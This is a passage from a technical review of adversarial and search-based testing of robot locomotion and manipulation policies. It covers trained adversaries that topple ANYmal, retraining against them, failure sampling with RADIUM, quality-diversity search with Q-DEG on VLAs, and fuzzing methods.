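### Standard push tests and human volunteers

The first controller under attack was deliberately simple, a small open-source network with no view of the terrain. In simulation, the robot walked forward over flat ground at 0.4 meters per second while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests within the same force limit:

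- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the trained adversary made the robot fall every time. Those trials put a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability of a fall, which would have been useless for judging what a 100-newton force can do.

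Apart from its training, the adversary's one advantage was that it could change the push at every control step, producing rapid sequences that the standard tests could not. But a second experiment suggests that it didn't need such rapid changes. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the same simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push with up to 100 newtons per axis and could also override the sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls. For a fair comparison, the researchers trained an adversary that could change its output only five times per second and, like the volunteers, had no access to joint readings.

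Three of the 100 volunteers made the robot fall. In their successful attacks it stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds, and against the adversary it stayed up for 1.38 seconds. The adversary also caused more violent falls, with the robot's body rolling at 5.04 radians per second, compared with 2.80 in the most violent fall caused by a volunteer. The adversary had more practice than the volunteers because it had learned from a large number of simulated rollouts. Still, the results show that a knowledgeable person testing by hand for a few minutes will usually miss a weakness that a trained adversary can exploit.

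### Attacking a field-proven controller

The controller from the DARPA competition was much harder to attack. It scans the terrain ahead, keeps a short memory of past observations, and had rarely failed in the field. Shi and colleagues used the limits in ANYmal's specification.

In the comparison between simulation and hardware, the adversary controlled only the commands and the orientation errors. The researchers stopped the real test just before the robot hit the ground, to protect it. Both the simulated and the real robot fell when the errors were limited to 3° and stayed up when the limit was 2°. This is good evidence that the weakness comes from the controller and not the simulator.

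The adversary toppled this controller only when it could use at least two kinds of disturbance, although each added kind enlarges the space it has to search. When it was limited to one kind, training found no damaging sequence, but one may still exist.

Flat ground may also be the easy case. In simulation, an adversary that could see the terrain first turned the robot toward the edge of a staircase and then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, the adversary attacked directly without turning the robot first.

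Controllers that aren't learned can also have this weakness. The same method, with the same limits on commands and orientation errors, toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, running a model predictive controller. This type of controller has no trained policy and plans each movement by calculating ahead with a physics model.

### Retraining against the adversary

Shi and colleagues then used the adversary to repair the competition controller. They resumed training in simulation from the existing weights, with the original reward, and changed only the disturbances. A simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the trained adversary, which could use all three kinds of disturbance. Otherwise, it faced the usual random disturbances. They kept the probability low because the adversary topples robots so easily that facing it often would teach the controller to move too cautiously.

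Later work on much simpler simulated robots also suggests a tradeoff. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) found that steadily raising the probability of adversarial disturbances during retraining lowered performance in normal conditions. Adjusting the probability based on the policy's performance reduced that loss.

Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary from scratch against the retrained ANYmal controller, but this second attack failed. The controller withstood orientation errors of up to 5°, in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator added extra pushes. On a wet, slippery whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance, while the retrained one recovered. The retrained robot also crossed rough slopes, slippery ditches, sand and steep mountain roads.

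Average performance hardly changed:

| Terrain | Change in average joint torque | Change in average speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | +0.42 newton-meters | +0.002 m/s |
| Rough | −1.76 newton-meters | −0.006 m/s |
| Standard stairs | +0.26 newton-meters | +0.008 m/s |
| Random stones | −0.26 newton-meters | +0.006 m/s |

After the extra training, the robot followed its speed commands slightly less accurately on three of the four terrains, but the largest increase in error was under 2% of a 0.5 m/s command. These figures rule out a general loss of performance, but not new failures in rare conditions. Because the comparison is between the controller before and after the extra training, part of the improvement may come from training longer and not from the adversary.

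### Patching one side and leaving the other open

Retraining against an adversary can protect a controller mainly from the disturbances that adversary was allowed to use. In one experiment with the simple controller, Shi and colleagues let the adversary push the robot sideways in only one direction. It made the robot fall, and they retrained the controller against it. They then trained a new adversary that could push in both directions. The robot fell again, mostly under pushes in the direction the first adversary could not use.

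In the other experiment, they created the weakness on purpose. They trained a controller with random pushes that always came within 45° of straight ahead or straight behind, never from the side. The first adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing it leftward. Retraining made the robot more resistant to leftward pushes, but a second adversary learned to topple it with rightward ones. The robot resisted pushes to both sides better only after retraining against the second adversary.

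The robot's body is roughly symmetrical, so an engineer could have guessed the second weakness from the first. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) found a similar pair with a different search method. It counted a four-legged robot as failing when the robot strayed too far from the commanded speed, and the failures formed two mirror-image groups of sideways and turning motion. A tester can easily check for such pairs by mirroring every disturbance in a recorded failure and running it again. Most weaknesses have no obvious mirror image and can only be found by searching again.

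### How to interpret a failed second attack

If a second adversary, trained against the repaired controller, fails to break it, the training may simply have missed a weakness. Shi and colleagues report that each training run settles on a single attack strategy, although a controller may have several weaknesses, and they acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find them all. After a repair blocks the easiest strategy, the next easiest may be too hard for the same training procedure to find.

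The failed attack on the competition controller is still stronger evidence of robustness than passing random tests. The same procedure had found a way to topple the original controller, and the second adversary could use larger orientation errors than the first. A tester can strengthen the evidence by training several adversaries from different random starting weights and with different auxiliary rewards. It also helps to attack the old controller with each new setup, because if an adversary can't topple a controller with a known weakness, its failure against the repaired one is no evidence that the repair worked.

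Failed attacks, however many, are evidence only about the disturbances the adversary could use. If the second adversary in the one-sided experiment had worked under the same restriction as the first, it might well have failed, and the robot would have looked safe. The attacks on the competition controller did not alter its 208 terrain-height readings, which Shi and colleagues think are probably vulnerable too. The attacks also did not include hardware faults. A controller that withstands every push and sensor error in the ANYmal tests could still collapse when a knee motor loses power. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to keep a 68-kilogram four-legged robot walking when a motor suddenly loses all power. They chose the moment of each fault at random instead of using an adversary, and tested the controller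 on uneven ground in simulation and on flat ground with the real robot.

### Whether domain randomization is enough

Domain randomization gives a policy some protection against an adversary. Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons. An adversary limited to the same force could still make it fall, but it withstood larger adversarial forces than a policy trained without random pushes. Retraining it against the adversary further increased the force it could withstand.

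*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, which also trains a four-legged robot against a learned disturbance, explains why random disturbances give the policy little practice on the most difficult cases. Random disturbances are generated without regard to what the robot is doing, so they seldom include the push that would be hardest to recover from at that moment.

The clearest measurements come from a humanoid. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Keep on Going*, trained controllers for the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, to cross difficult terrain and to imitate recorded human movements. Their adversary worked within the same limits as the random disturbances used in training. It could alter sensor readings, for example joint angles by 0.015 radians (about 0.9°), and motor torques by 5%. It could also distort the robot's map of the ground, which the ANYmal attacks had left alone. The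 table gives the share of simulated rollouts in which the robot completed its task:

| How the controller trained | Success under random disturbances | Success under the trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Without disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| With domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against an adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomization gave no benefit against an adversary with the same limits (second column), although the first column alone would suggest that it had solved most of the problem. The 95.7% calls for more caution than the zeros, because a controller can learn to resist only the particular adversary it trained with. The figure is strong evidence of robustness only if it also holds against new adversaries trained against the finished controller.

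Randomization also misses whatever its designers didn't think to vary. Training against an adversary is one remedy, and adding disturbances directly to the joint torques during training is another. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested policies for the TOCABI humanoid in a simulation with springs in the joints, which training had not included. The policy trained with ordinary domain randomization stopped moving. The one trained with torque disturbances kept walking at 0.36 meters per second, but that was 55% below the commanded speed.

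### The smallest damaging disturbance

A success rate depends on which disturbances the tester applies, so the smallest disturbance that can make the robot fall is more useful to an engineer. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) notes that conventional walking controllers typically have no explicit measure of how much disturbance they can tolerate, so engineers often assess robustness only after deployment.

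Shi and colleagues used adversaries to estimate this threshold. They varied the force limit at random during the adversary's training and included the current limit in its observations, so that one adversary learned to attack at many strengths. They then lowered the limit step by step until the robot stayed up, and recorded the smallest one that still led to a fall:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \min\{\epsilon : \text{an adversary limited to } \epsilon \text{ makes the robot fall}\}$$

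They repeated this on several terrains for the policy trained without random pushes, the one trained with them, and the one retrained against an adversary. Judged by the thresholds, the policy trained without pushes was the least robust and the retrained policy the most. Its advantage was clearest on uneven ground.

The measured threshold $\hat{\epsilon}$ can only overstate the robot's real tolerance. If an adversary topples a robot at 60 newtons but not at 50, then 60 newtons is enough to topple it, but a better adversary might need only 40. A weak adversary therefore makes a controller look more robust than it is. A comparison of two controllers is fair only if the testers put equal effort into attacking both.

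Testing with fixed pushes overstates a robot's tolerance in the same way. *HAFO* (2025), a method for training the Unitree G1 to work under strong outside forces, tests the simulated robot by pushing it in eight horizontal directions. The force is either constant or lasts one second, and the tester increases it until the robot loses its balance. These thresholds are easy to repeat and work well for comparing policies. But they apply only to steady pushes, and ANYmal's simple controller withstood steady pushes at the full 100 newtons but fell under a sequence of forces with the same limit.

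### Adversarial training on humanoids since 2024

On ANYmal, the researchers trained one adversary and then repaired the controller. Zhang and colleagues alternate between the two throughout training, with 100 rounds of updates for the adversary, then 100 for the controller, and so on. Each new adversary therefore faces the latest version of the controller. They kept the smoothness penalty from the ANYmal study and a reward based on falls and instability, and they added a charge for every time step in which the adversary interferes:

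$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\hat{R}_t\right]-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T} b_t$$

The variable $b_t$ is 1 if the adversary disturbs the robot at time step $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{R}_t$ is the adversary's reward for destabilizing the robot. Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each disturbed time step, not the smoothness coefficient in the ANYmal objective. The penalty encourages the adversary to save its disturbances for moments when the robot is vulnerable. For example, as the humanoid walked over flat ground toward a staircase, the adversary did nothing until the robot was about to climb. A few disturbed time steps were then enough to make the robot fall.

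When Zhang and colleagues trained a controller against an adversary that interfered at every step, the controller did worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with domain randomization alone. Constant attacks kept the robot in unusual states, so it had less practice at normal walking. Raising the adversary's penalty for attacking from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the controller, but raising it to 10 made attacks so rare that the controller learned little from them.

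*Taming the Adversary* (2026) restrains the adversary differently, by scoring it on the cost it causes divided by the squared size of its disturbances. On a simulated cart balancing a double pendulum, this outperformed every other method tested at every force level, including one beyond the adversary's training limit. The benefit varied between the paper's two tasks, neither of which involved a walking robot. In *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) control a humanoid's upper and lower body with separate policies and train them against each other.

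The best evidence that adversarial training helps in ordinary use comes from the real Unitree G1, with no adversary present. Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials per controller on each of five kinds of ground:

| Ground | Trained with domain randomization | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

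The average success rate rose from about 65% to 90%. The first controller often tripped on thin ridges where two surfaces met, because the ridges were too narrow to show up reliably on the robot's map of the ground. The second controller usually kept its balance on them. In a separate test, the robot had to perform a two-minute dance. The controller trained with domain randomization drifted further and further from the intended movements and lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the adversarially trained one finished the routine.

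## Finding many different failures

An adversary like the one that toppled ANYmal finds one way to make the robot fall and keeps using it, but an engineer repairing the controller needs to know all the important ways it can fail. Sampling methods search for these failures by drawing conditions at random, in proportion to how plausible and harmful they are. Quality-diversity methods divide the possible conditions into cells and keep the worst condition found in each.

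### Why a worst-case search repeats itself

An optimizer that searches only for the worst failure won't necessarily report the second worst. Suppose a delivery robot loses 14 points when it falls on a wet floor and 12 when it hits a glass door. Once the search finds the fall, it uses its remaining rollouts to test slightly different wet floors instead of glass doors. A gradient-based search moves from its starting condition to the nearest local maximum in points lost, so it usually returns a single failure, which may not be the worst. Restarting the search helps only if some of the new starting conditions are near other maxima.

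Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem. In *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, Tong, He and colleagues (2026) searched for instruction wordings that make VLAs fail. They report that standard adversaries tend to settle on a few trivial or repetitive patterns because they are rewarded only for causing failures. Their own method also aims for variety, and its instructions lowered average task success in simulation from 93.3% to 5.9%, so variety doesn't have to weaken an attack.

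If a search keeps finding similar failures, its results are misleading, because a long list of failures looks like thorough testing. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) report that the failures of VLAs are sparse and clustered, so a search can easily find one cluster and keep reporting new failures from it without reaching any others.

Repetition also harms retraining, because a policy trained on failures that over-represent some cases overfits to those cases and becomes less robust. It may also appear fixed when it isn't. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) used gradient descent to design a flight plan for a group of drones in uncertain wind, alternating between finding worse winds and improving the plan. The final plan handled every failure the search had predicted, but a test on 100,000 random conditions still produced a long tail of bad outcomes. The same happened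 with a schedule for a power grid.

Variety alone isn't enough either, because many unusual conditions are harmless. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* compares versions of one search on a driving task, where a failure means the car's vision system misses too much of the vehicles around it. A higher spread score in the table means the failures found are further apart.

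| What guides the search | Tests that found a failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Spread score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Variety only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Both | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |

The search guided only by predicted failure found the most failures, but they were the most alike. The fewest of them were severe, though the differences in the severe column are too small to rely on.

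### Weighing plausibility against severity

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, replace the search for a maximum with random sampling. Their method gives each condition $x$ a weight and draws conditions in proportion to it:

$$w(x) = p(x)\,e^{-[J^*-J(x)]_+}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the condition is in use, $J(x)$ is the cost of the resulting rollout, and $J^*$ is the cost at which a rollout counts as a failure. The bracket is a function called an exponential linear unit:

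$$[z]_+ = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > 0\\ e^{z}-1 & \text{if } z \le 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold $J^*$ is 10. A common condition, with $p(x)$ set to 1 for convenience, leads to a cost of 8. Its bracket is 2, so its weight is $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. A second condition is one-twentieth as likely and leads to a cost of 12. Its bracket is $e^{-2}-1$, or −0.865, so its weight is $e^{0.865}/20$, or about 0.12. The two weights are close, so the sampler will return the two conditions almost equally often. An equally common condition that leads to a cost of only 2 has a weight of 0.0003 and will hardly ever appear.

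The bracket can't fall below −1, which limits how much severity can raise a condition's weight. If the rare condition cost 1,000 instead of 12, its weight would rise only from 0.12 to 0.136. Dawson and Fan's earlier formula, $p(x)e^{J(x)}$, had no such limit. It would give the rare condition 2.7 times the weight of the common one at a cost of 12, and about 8,000 times at a cost of 20, so one extreme failure could outweigh everything else.

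Some of the samples from the newer formula are near misses, so the tester still has to apply the failure criterion to each one. The common condition in the example, for instance, has a cost of 8, which is below the threshold. The scale of the cost also affects which conditions are sampled. Multiplying all the costs and the threshold by ten would give this near miss a weight of about two in a billion, and it would disappear from the samples.

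The formula also requires the tester to know $p(x)$, which Dawson and Fan call a notable limitation. The tester can estimate $p(x)$ from the robot's logs for pushes or sensor errors, but estimating it for a particular arrangement of kitchen objects is much harder.

### Moving between groups of failures

*RADIUM* draws conditions in these proportions using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard family of sampling algorithms. In its simplest form, the sampler starts from a plausible condition, makes a small random change, and runs the policy. If the new condition has a higher weight, the sampler moves there. If the weight is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the old, so it can leave a failure after finding it. In the example, it would accept a step from the common condition to the rare one 88% of the time, whereas an optimizer that accepts only higher weights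 would reject it.

A faster version also uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each condition affects the cost. It shifts the random steps toward higher weights, but it needs a simulator that can calculate these gradients, including through the camera image if the policy uses one. Dawson and colleagues prove that this version converges quickly if the cost changes smoothly, an assumption that fails when rigid objects collide.

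Both versions can still get stuck if the conditions between two groups of failures have weights close to zero. *RADIUM* therefore introduces the cost gradually, a technique called tempering. It multiplies the bracket by a number $\tau$ that rises from 0 toward 1 during the search:

| $\tau$ | Common condition, cost 2 | Common condition, cost 8 | Rare condition, cost 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
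| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.077 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.135 | 0.12 |

At first the cost has no effect, and the samplers spread out over all plausible conditions. While $\tau$ is small, they can move through the safe conditions between groups of failures. As $\tau$ grows, they gather in the groups they have reached. In the experiments, $\tau$ reached 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.92 halfway through, so most of the free exploration happened early.

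A sampler can also return the right kinds of failure in the wrong proportions. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the output of two samplers with failures collected by plain random simulation. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst conditions found so far, returned too many failures from some rare regions and too few from others. A diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into samples, matched the true failures better. On a measure of how densely true failures surround the samples, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.64 for the cross-entropy method.

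### Searching and repairing in turn

A retrained policy may handle every recorded failure and still have others, as the drone flight plan did. *RADIUM* therefore alternates between repair and search, keeping a population of candidate policies and a population of failures. In each round, it samples new policies that do better on the current failures, then samples new failures that defeat the current policies. The weight of a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

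$$w(\theta) = p_0(\theta)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\theta,x_i)-J^*\right]_+\right)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the current failures and $p_0(\theta)$ favors policies close to the original. The order of subtraction in the bracket is reversed, so a policy loses weight steadily for every point above the threshold and gains very little for going far below it. Suppose one policy has costs of 2, 2 and 14 on three recorded failures, and another has a cost of 9 on each. With a threshold of 10, the second gets 3.7 times the weight of the first if both are equally close to the original, although its average cost is higher. It no longer fails in any of the three conditions.

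The algorithm returns the highest-weighted policy and a new set of failures found against the latest policies. An engineer can examine these remaining failures before deciding whether to use the repaired policy.

Dawson and colleagues tested this in 2024 on 12 simulated problems, including driving, drone flight and grasping with camera images. They gave each repair method the same number of simulated rollouts, then measured each resulting policy's failure rate in 1,000 random conditions. On the problems without cameras, the versions of *RADIUM* with and without gradients each produced lower failure rates than existing methods of the same type. On the camera problems, both versions achieved low failure rates, while ordinary gradient descent against worst cases did no better than an older search without gradients. Dawson and colleagues suspect that the renderer's gradients were unreliable on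 these problems. *RADIUM* can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient, but plain gradient descent can't.

The hardware test used a race car at one-tenth scale that had to overtake two other cars. Its controller combined a planned path, a rule for avoiding rear-end collisions, and a neural network that steered using a depth camera. The crashes predicted in simulation also happened on the real car. Dawson and colleagues then repaired the policy entirely in simulation and tested both versions in randomly drawn conditions:

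| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated trials | Failures in 20 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% |

In the hardware trials, the original policy failed five times and the repaired policy failed once, which is encouraging but weak evidence by itself. If the two policies were equally reliable, chance would split six failures at least this unevenly in favor of the repaired one about 9% of the time. The simulation results are much stronger evidence. The hardware trials do show that the simulator underestimated the original policy's failure rate, because at the simulated rate of 4.4%, five or more failures in 20 trials would occur less than 0.2% of the time. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't predict failures that the simulator doesn't model, such as those from a loose cable.

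The neural networks in these camera experiments had between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters, whereas VLAs have billions. The repair step samples whole policies, which would be much harder at that size. Searching for failures is easier to scale up, because the gradient-free version only has to run the policy.

### Keeping the worst condition in each cell

A tester who can't estimate how common each condition is can use quality diversity, a family of search methods originally used to produce collections of varied designs and behaviors. The tester chooses descriptors, measurements that distinguish one result from another, and divides their range into cells. For a robot that picks up bowls, the descriptors might be the bowl's position and the lamp's brightness. The search stores its findings in an archive with one place per cell.

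To add to the archive, the search picks a stored condition, changes it slightly, and runs the policy under the new condition. It then compares the new failure rate only with that of the condition already in the same cell. Suppose the archive holds a scene with the bowl on the left in bright light, where the policy fails 75% of the time. The search would discard a second scene of this type with a failure rate of 50%. But it would keep a scene with the bowl on the right in dim light and a failure rate of 25%, if that scene's cell is empty. An ordinary optimizer would prefer the 50% scene to the 25% one.

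Keeping mild failures in the archive can help the search find severe ones. A small change to the dim scene may produce a scene in which the policy almost always fails, and a search that had discarded the dim scene would be less likely to find it. QDFuzz, a tool for testing reinforcement-learning agents, also uses quality diversity.

*From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that trying to speed up the search by choosing the worst failures as parents more often gains little and can do damage. It tested different rules for choosing parents in a variant of quality diversity that has no fixed cells and keeps results that are far from any equal or better ones. It measured the total quality and variety of the archive with a single score. In a simulation of a four-legged walker, a moderate preference for high-scoring parents, which made the best 7.4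 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, gave about the same archive score as choosing at random. A strong preference, with a ratio of about 22,000, lowered the archive score by 64%.

The loss was almost entirely in variety. The archive's coverage of the descriptor space fell from nearly 100% to 52%, while the best single result hardly changed. Calamita and colleagues also found that results with a long line of ancestors in the archive tended to survive longer, but choosing parents on that basis did not help either. They used standard benchmarks in which the archive collects good movements, so the finding still needs testing on a search for failures. Until then, choosing parents at random is a sensible default.

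### Q-DEG: cells based on the policy's own activations

The descriptors determine which failures count as different. If an archive sorts failures by tablecloth color, it may contain the same failure under a hundred different colors. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which presents a system for generating industrial robot tasks, similarly warns that different layouts do not necessarily require different abilities from a policy.

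Zhao and colleagues address this in their method, Q-DEG, published in October 2026, by sorting scenes according to how the VLA processes them. They tested it on ten tasks from LIBERO in which a robot arm has to put a particular bowl on a plate. The search goes through these steps for each scene:

1. Choose values for the 25 numbers that describe the scene.
2. Adjust the scene if it no longer matches the instruction.
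3. Run the VLA four times and record the share of failures.
4. Record the VLA's internal activations, the numbers its last layers compute just before it produces an action.
5. Reduce the activations to two numbers, which determine the scene's cell.
6. Compare the scene with the one already in that cell.

The fifth step is needed because the activations consist of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the VLA. Even with ten divisions per number, a grid over 1,024 of them would have $10^{1024}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, and keep the first two. These account for about half of the variation. Scenes whose activations differ only in the other half fall in the same cell, so the archive can still discard a distinct failure. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which a tester may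 not have for a commercial policy.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran two other searches with the same budget of 3,200 rollouts, enough to test 800 scenes four times each. One drew random scenes close to the original layouts. The other used CMA-ES, an optimizer that repeatedly samples candidate scenes and shifts its sampling toward those with the most failures. They counted a scene as adversarial if the VLA failed in some but not all of its four rollouts.

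All three searches found hundreds of such scenes. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but its scenes clustered around a few layouts. For π0.5, the most robust of the three VLAs, Q-DEG found more. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its use of stored scenes as intermediate steps toward unusual ones. Q-DEG's scenes were also the most varied for every VLA, but this measurement compares images of the scenes, so failures in scenes that look different may still have the same cause.

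Drawing from the full range of all 25 numbers did not work as a substitute. It produced varied scenes, but the weaker VLAs failed every time in most of them. Out of 800 scenes, an average of 0 counted as adversarial for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

### The selection effect of four rollouts

Four rollouts are too few to tell whether a scene is really difficult. If the VLA's true failure rate in a scene is $q$, the chance of getting both a failure and a success in four independent rollouts is

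$$1-(1-q)^4-q^4$$

| True failure rate in the scene | Chance that four rollouts label it adversarial |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 68% |
| 95% | 19% |

A scene in which the VLA succeeds 95% of the time has a 19% chance of being labeled adversarial. If all 800 scenes in a search were like this, the search would report about 148 adversarial scenes, even though the policy is fairly reliable in all of them. A scene in which the VLA fails 95% of the time has the same 19% chance of getting the label.

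The archive adds its own bias because it keeps the scene with the highest recorded failure rate in each cell, which may not be the scene with the highest true rate. Suppose the search tries ten scenes in the same cell, running each four times, and the policy's true failure rate is 25% in every scene. The chance that the policy fails three or more times in at least one scene is about 41%. When that happens, the archive shows a failure rate of at least 75% for the cell instead of 25%.

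Fresh rollouts correct both errors. A tester could run each labeled scene another 20 times and keep it only if the policy fails at least three times. A scene with a true failure rate of 5% would be kept about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 25% about 91% of the time. The first four results should not count toward the 20, because the search selected the scene based on them. This takes five times as many rollouts per scene as the original test, but only for the scenes the search reports.

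### Retraining on the model's own successes

Zhao and colleagues used the scenes to improve each VLA without collecting new demonstrations. They trained it to imitate its own successful rollouts. If a VLA succeeds once in four attempts, imitating that attempt makes the movements that worked more likely next time. The method does not use information about what went wrong in the failed rollouts.

They set aside a fifth of each search's adversarial scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after retraining on Q-DEG's rollouts:

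| VLA | Original LIBERO tasks | Held-out Q-DEG scenes | Held-out random scenes | Held-out CMA-ES scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 54.8% → 56.1% | 29.2% → 48.7% | 27.9% → 29.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 45.8% → 75.8% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 38.0% → 81.8% | 77.4% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 58.0% |

The best result is π0.5's rise from 38.0% to 81.8% on Q-DEG's own scenes. The same search produced the training and test scenes, so many are probably similar, and the result may not extend to other kinds of scene. On CMA-ES's scenes, π0.5 improved by only 3 points, while retraining on CMA-ES's own rollouts did better, reaching 69.2%. Improvement on one search's scenes therefore doesn't always extend to another's.

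π0-FAST benefited least. It gained less than 2 points on the scenes from Q-DEG and CMA-ES and lost more than 7 on the original tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will meet unusual scenes. If nearly all of its work resembles the original tasks, the retrained version is worse.

π0.5's success rate on the original tasks fell only from 98.4% to 95.6%, but over 500 rollouts that is an increase from 8 failures to 22, some of which are probably regression faults. Retraining on scenes from the other searches usually caused larger losses. After retraining on the random scenes, π0.5 succeeded in only 85.6% of rollouts on the original tasks. OpenVLA-OFT was an exception, with a success rate of 94.8% after retraining on random scenes and 93.8% after Q-DEG.

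The original tasks and the random scenes allow a fairer comparison of Q-DEG and CMA-ES, because neither search chose them. On both, all three VLAs succeeded more often after retraining with Q-DEG than with CMA-ES, by 2 to 7 points on the original tasks and about 5 to 11 points on the random scenes. This supports the idea that varied failures make better training material. For π0.5, though, Q-DEG also found more scenes than CMA-ES, so part of its advantage there may come from having more examples.

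### Trials on a real arm

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether retraining in simulation helps a real robot. They used π0.5 to control a Kinova JACO arm in two tasks, reaching for a bowl at the center of a table and for one next to a plate. They first trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations per task. They then ran each search for 832 rollouts in simulated copies of the two setups and retrained a separate version of π0.5 on each search's successes. They gave a baseline version the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations, so longer training alone can't explain a difference between the versions.

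Each version had 20 real trials per task, and trials alternated between versions so that changes in the room would affect them equally. A trial succeeded if the arm got its gripper around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. The arm did not have to lift the bowl, so this test is easier than the full task of picking it up and putting it down.

Zhao and colleagues report that retraining with Q-DEG improved performance on the real arm, and the gripper's final positions suggest why. When the target was the bowl next to the plate, the unmodified policy often moved to an empty area to the upper right of it, and the policy retrained with CMA-ES often ended up to the lower right. Both seem to have learned where a bowl usually stood in training. The policy retrained with Q-DEG moved toward the bowl more consistently. Twenty trials per task are enough to reveal a pattern like this, but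 too few to measure a small difference in success rates.

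## Comparing search methods on an equal budget

Researchers tested the searches described so far on different robots and with different budgets, so their results can't show which one a tester should use. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues directly compared five search methods and plain random testing, giving each 12 hours on the same simulated tasks. All five methods are forms of fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a tool keeps altering a program's inputs until one crashes the program.

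### How fuzzing works

When the program is a policy, the input is a starting condition, such as the ground ahead of a walking robot. A fuzzer keeps a pool of starting conditions, called seeds. It picks a seed, makes a small random change called a mutation, and runs the policy from the new condition. If the policy fails, the fuzzer records the condition. Otherwise, it adds the condition to the pool only if it looks promising.

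The five methods differ mainly in what they treat as promising. MDPFuzz, which Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, introduced, favors seeds where a small change has a large effect on the total reward $R$:

$$\text{sensitivity}(s)=\frac{|R(s)-R(s+\Delta)|}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $s$ is the seed and $\Delta$ is a small random change to it. Suppose a change of size 0.1 lowers the reward from 280 to 200 for one seed and from 280 to 276 for another. Their sensitivities are 800 and 40, so MDPFuzz picks the first seed 20 times as often. It adds a mutated condition to the pool if its reward is lower than the original seed's. The first version also added conditions that led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

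MDPFuzz's second rule, which relies on calculating unfamiliarity, did not help it find more failures. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) rebuilt the tool and ran it with and without the rule on seven tasks. The version without it found at least as many failures on every task, and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. Calculating unfamiliarity also more than doubled the running time on all but one task. For this reason, Kang and colleagues tested an updated version of MDPFuzz.

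The other four methods put more weight on variety:

- CureFuzz, by He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measures how new a rollout is with two small neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output for every state the policy reaches. The predictions are good for familiar kinds of state, so a large error is a sign of something new.
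- G-Model, by Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, generates test conditions with a diffusion model and favors those that end in new final states.
- SeqDivFuzz compares each rollout with earlier ones while it is still running, and stops it early if it looks too similar.
- QDFuzz applies quality diversity. In the experiments by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, the cells stood for kinds of behavior, such as how far a walker got and how much its body tilted, and the worst condition was the one with the lowest reward.

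Pang and colleagues mutate only the starting condition, because changing the scene in the middle of a rollout can produce unrealistic jumps. Such fuzzers therefore don't search for timed sequences of pushes like those that toppled ANYmal.

### The design of the comparison

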